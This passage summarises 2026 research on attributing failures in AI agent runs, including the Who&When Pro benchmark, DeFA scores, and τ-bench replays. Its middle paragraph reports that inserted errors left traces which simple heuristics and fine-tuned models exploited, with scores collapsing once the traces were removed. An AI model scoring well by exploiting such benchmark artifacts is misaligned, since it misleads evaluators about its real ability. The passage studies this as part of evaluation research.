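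According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor, was built by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed, which gave 12,326 failures with a known cause. Exact accuracy is far higher on these failures. With GLM-5.2, DeFA scored 80.3% and the single prompt 69.7% on 300 of the text runs.

Inserted errors can leave traces, however. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in runs from ALFAgent, one of the benchmark's agent frameworks, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Models fine-tuned on these labels scored 41 points higher than GPT-4.1, but their scores fell by up to 99 points when the researchers added relevant reasoning after the error. Canale and Soulis also cite a finding that always blaming the last step is right 67% to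 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. In their own test, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

Some failures may not come from any single step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed failed runs from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Even when it considered every point in each run, it found only 39 of 257 failures recoverable.
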